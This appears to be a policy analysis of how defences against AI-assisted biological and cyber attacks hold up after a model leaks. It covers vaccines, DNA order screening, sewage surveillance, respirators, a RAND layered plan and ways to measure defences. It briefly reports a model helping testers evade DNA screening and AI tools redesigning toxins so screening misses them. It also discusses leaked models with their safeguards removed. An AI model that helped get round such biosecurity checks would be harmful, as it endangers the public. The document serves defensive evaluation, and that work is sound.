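Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expects defenders to be worse off in biology, because an attack could be quick while the defence would take years. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccines.

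| Defence | What it blocks | Coverage | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Serious illness in people who have had it | None for a new agent until somebody develops one | 11 months to the first COVID-19 vaccines, and nearly another year to reach half the world |
| Screening of DNA orders | Attackers who have to buy genetic material | Most large suppliers, many of them voluntarily | Months to update the software, probably years to bind every supplier |
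| Early detection | Nothing directly, but it gives every other defence more time | Mostly known diseases, in some cities and airports | Probably years for a national network |
| Respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air) | Infection through the air, whatever the agent | Mainly hospitals and some industries | Months to manufacture, but people can stockpile them in advance |

The COVID-19 vaccines only partly support Amodei's timetable. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccine that December. Development was therefore faster than "multi-year" suggests, but most of the world's population had to wait until late 2021 or longer for a dose. The developers were also lucky that scientists had studied related viruses for years and that this one was fairly easy to vaccinate against.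 CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut development to 100 days, but manufacturers would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to give them.

DNA suppliers can screen orders by comparing the sequences with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the attacker's instructions came from a leaked model, a free one or a textbook. An industry consortium whose members screen their orders says they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity to make DNA. However, when Esvelt's group at MIT sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 filled them.

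American policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA has relied mainly on conditions attached to research funding. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Funding conditions do not apply to buyers who pay privately, or to foreign suppliers that have no American researchers as customers.

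Screening is the biological defence most like software, because suppliers can repair it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. They then worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of the redesigned toxins. However, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra helped SecureBio's testers evade such checks, which suggests that a leaked model could keep looking for new gaps.

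Early detection is valuable because infections grow exponentially. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, an outbreak detected two weeks earlier has about one twenty-fifth as many infected people when it is found (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). Testing sewage can provide this early warning. In 2022, laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered children extra vaccine doses before anyone was known to be paralysed. But the laboratories knew which virus to look for and a vaccine already existed, which might not be the case for an engineered virus.

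Respirators work even when nobody has identified the agent, which makes them the closest biological equivalent of a well-configured firewall. The National Audit Office found that better firewall settings would have protected health service computers from WannaCry even if they had not been patched. The obstacle is having enough respirators on the first day. In March 2020, the American health department said its national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a year of full pandemic.

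### RAND's layers after a leak

In August 2026 RAND published a plan that combines such defences. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, it contains nine measures and treats preparation for an outbreak as deterrence, since an attacker gains less from attacking a country that can contain the disease. In an October interview with RAND, lead author Steph Guerra described the plan's four layers as limiting access to dangerous information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack quickly while identifying who was behind it.

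A leak mostly destroys the first layer, safeguards on models, for anyone who has a copy. Guerra thinks these safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a state with a weapons programme, which early detection and the threat of being identified might deter. A leak therefore removes the layer that works best against lone attackers. The threat of being identified is also least likely to deter someone who is prepared to die or wants the credit. Defence against such a person would depend mostly on screening, detection and protective equipment, none of which yet covers everyone.

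There may still be time to improve defences. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. She would also require checks on anyone requesting the data most open to misuse. That could slow medical research, because scientists now share most biological data freely.

### Repairing software and protecting people

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
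| Speed of repair | About two weeks to write a repair for a serious flaw, and a median of 43 days to install one | 11 months to develop the first COVID-19 vaccines, and nearly another year to give half the world a dose |
| Cost to the defender | $1.2 million to search the core of Linux, $5 billion for one large repair programme | Over $10 billion for Operation Warp Speed, which dealt with a single disease |
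| Size of one failure | WannaCry: over 200,000 computers and an estimated $8 billion in damage | A pandemic like COVID-19: about 30 million deaths on Greenblatt's figure |

Software defence is not cheap, but most of its advantages come from being able to copy software. A maintainer writes a repair once, and millions of machines can install it at almost no extra cost, whereas somebody has to manufacture every vaccine dose and respirator. Copying also lets the owner of a wrecked computer restore it from a backup.

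Software companies can also rehearse a cyberattack by using the model that leaked to attack their own products, then fixing whatever it breaks. But if a vaccine maker asked the same model for a list of dangerous viruses, the list itself would be hazardous, and many of the viruses on it would each need a separate vaccine. Only general defences, such as respirators and clean indoor air, avoid this problem.

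For these reasons, lasting danger is more plausible in biology than in hacking, even though researchers are less sure how much models help in biology. Models have broken into real companies, so there is little doubt that they can help hackers, but defenders can start closing the same weaknesses within weeks. In biology, the novice trial could not show whether models helped with the laboratory work. But if a leaked model does help, its holder will probably benefit for years, because nobody can complete the defences much sooner.

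Defences vary within both cybersecurity and biosecurity. If a hospital scanner can't be updated, a leaked model could help attackers exploit it for as long as the hospital uses it. A country that screened every DNA order and stored a good respirator for every essential worker could limit the harm of a biological attack from the first day, without waiting for a vaccine.

### Measuring whether a defence has worked

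A defence can cancel a leaked model's effect on the overall danger without making the model useless to attackers. Suppose attackers succeed against 10% of their targets before a leak and 40% after it. Defenders then improve their networks until attackers succeed against 10% with the model and 3% without it. The danger is back to its level before the leak, but the model still more than triples an attacker's chance of success, and without the leak the same defences would have cut the rate to 3%. To show this, a test has to measure the success rate both with and without the model.

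For hacking, testers could run an unchanged copy of the leaked model every few months, with the same computing budget, against networks like those organisations use at the time. They would have to include unpatched machines and use the best available supporting software, since attackers will improve that too. They would then repeat the attacks with the best model anyone could download before the leak. AISI's simulated networks are a start, but the one it used for Kimi K3 had no active defenders.

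Testers can also estimate how many flaws a model could still find, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams separately run the model on the same program, and each finds 200 flaws. If 150 flaws are on both lists, each team has found about 75% of what the model can find (150 ÷ 200), and the total is about 267 (200 × 200 ÷ 150). The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws.

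Even a high repair rate can leave a machine exposed. If a machine has ten flaws that the model can exploit, and its owner has a 90% chance of having closed each one, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are closed is only 35% (0.9^10). A count of repairs such as Anthropic's is therefore a poor guide to safety. It is better to check whether attacks stop working, as Poland's national cybersecurity team did on a small scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the team used AI to help find six flaws in one manufacturer's network routers, then confirmed that the manufacturer's repairs prevented the attacks the team had observed.

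Nobody can test a biological defence with a real attack, but testers can measure its parts:

- the share of disguised test orders that DNA suppliers catch
- the number of days between the release of a harmless tracer and the first alarm
- the share of essential workers who have a respirator that fits, and how long the supply would last
- the time from a new virus's genetic sequence to the first 100 million doses of a vaccine

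The first of these can also show whether a defence has offset a particular model. One authorised team would design its test orders using the original copy of the leaked model with its safeguards removed, and another would use only what was available before the leak. If suppliers caught nearly all the orders, and caught both teams' equally often, the model would no longer help an attacker to buy genetic material, though it might still help someone who already had the material.
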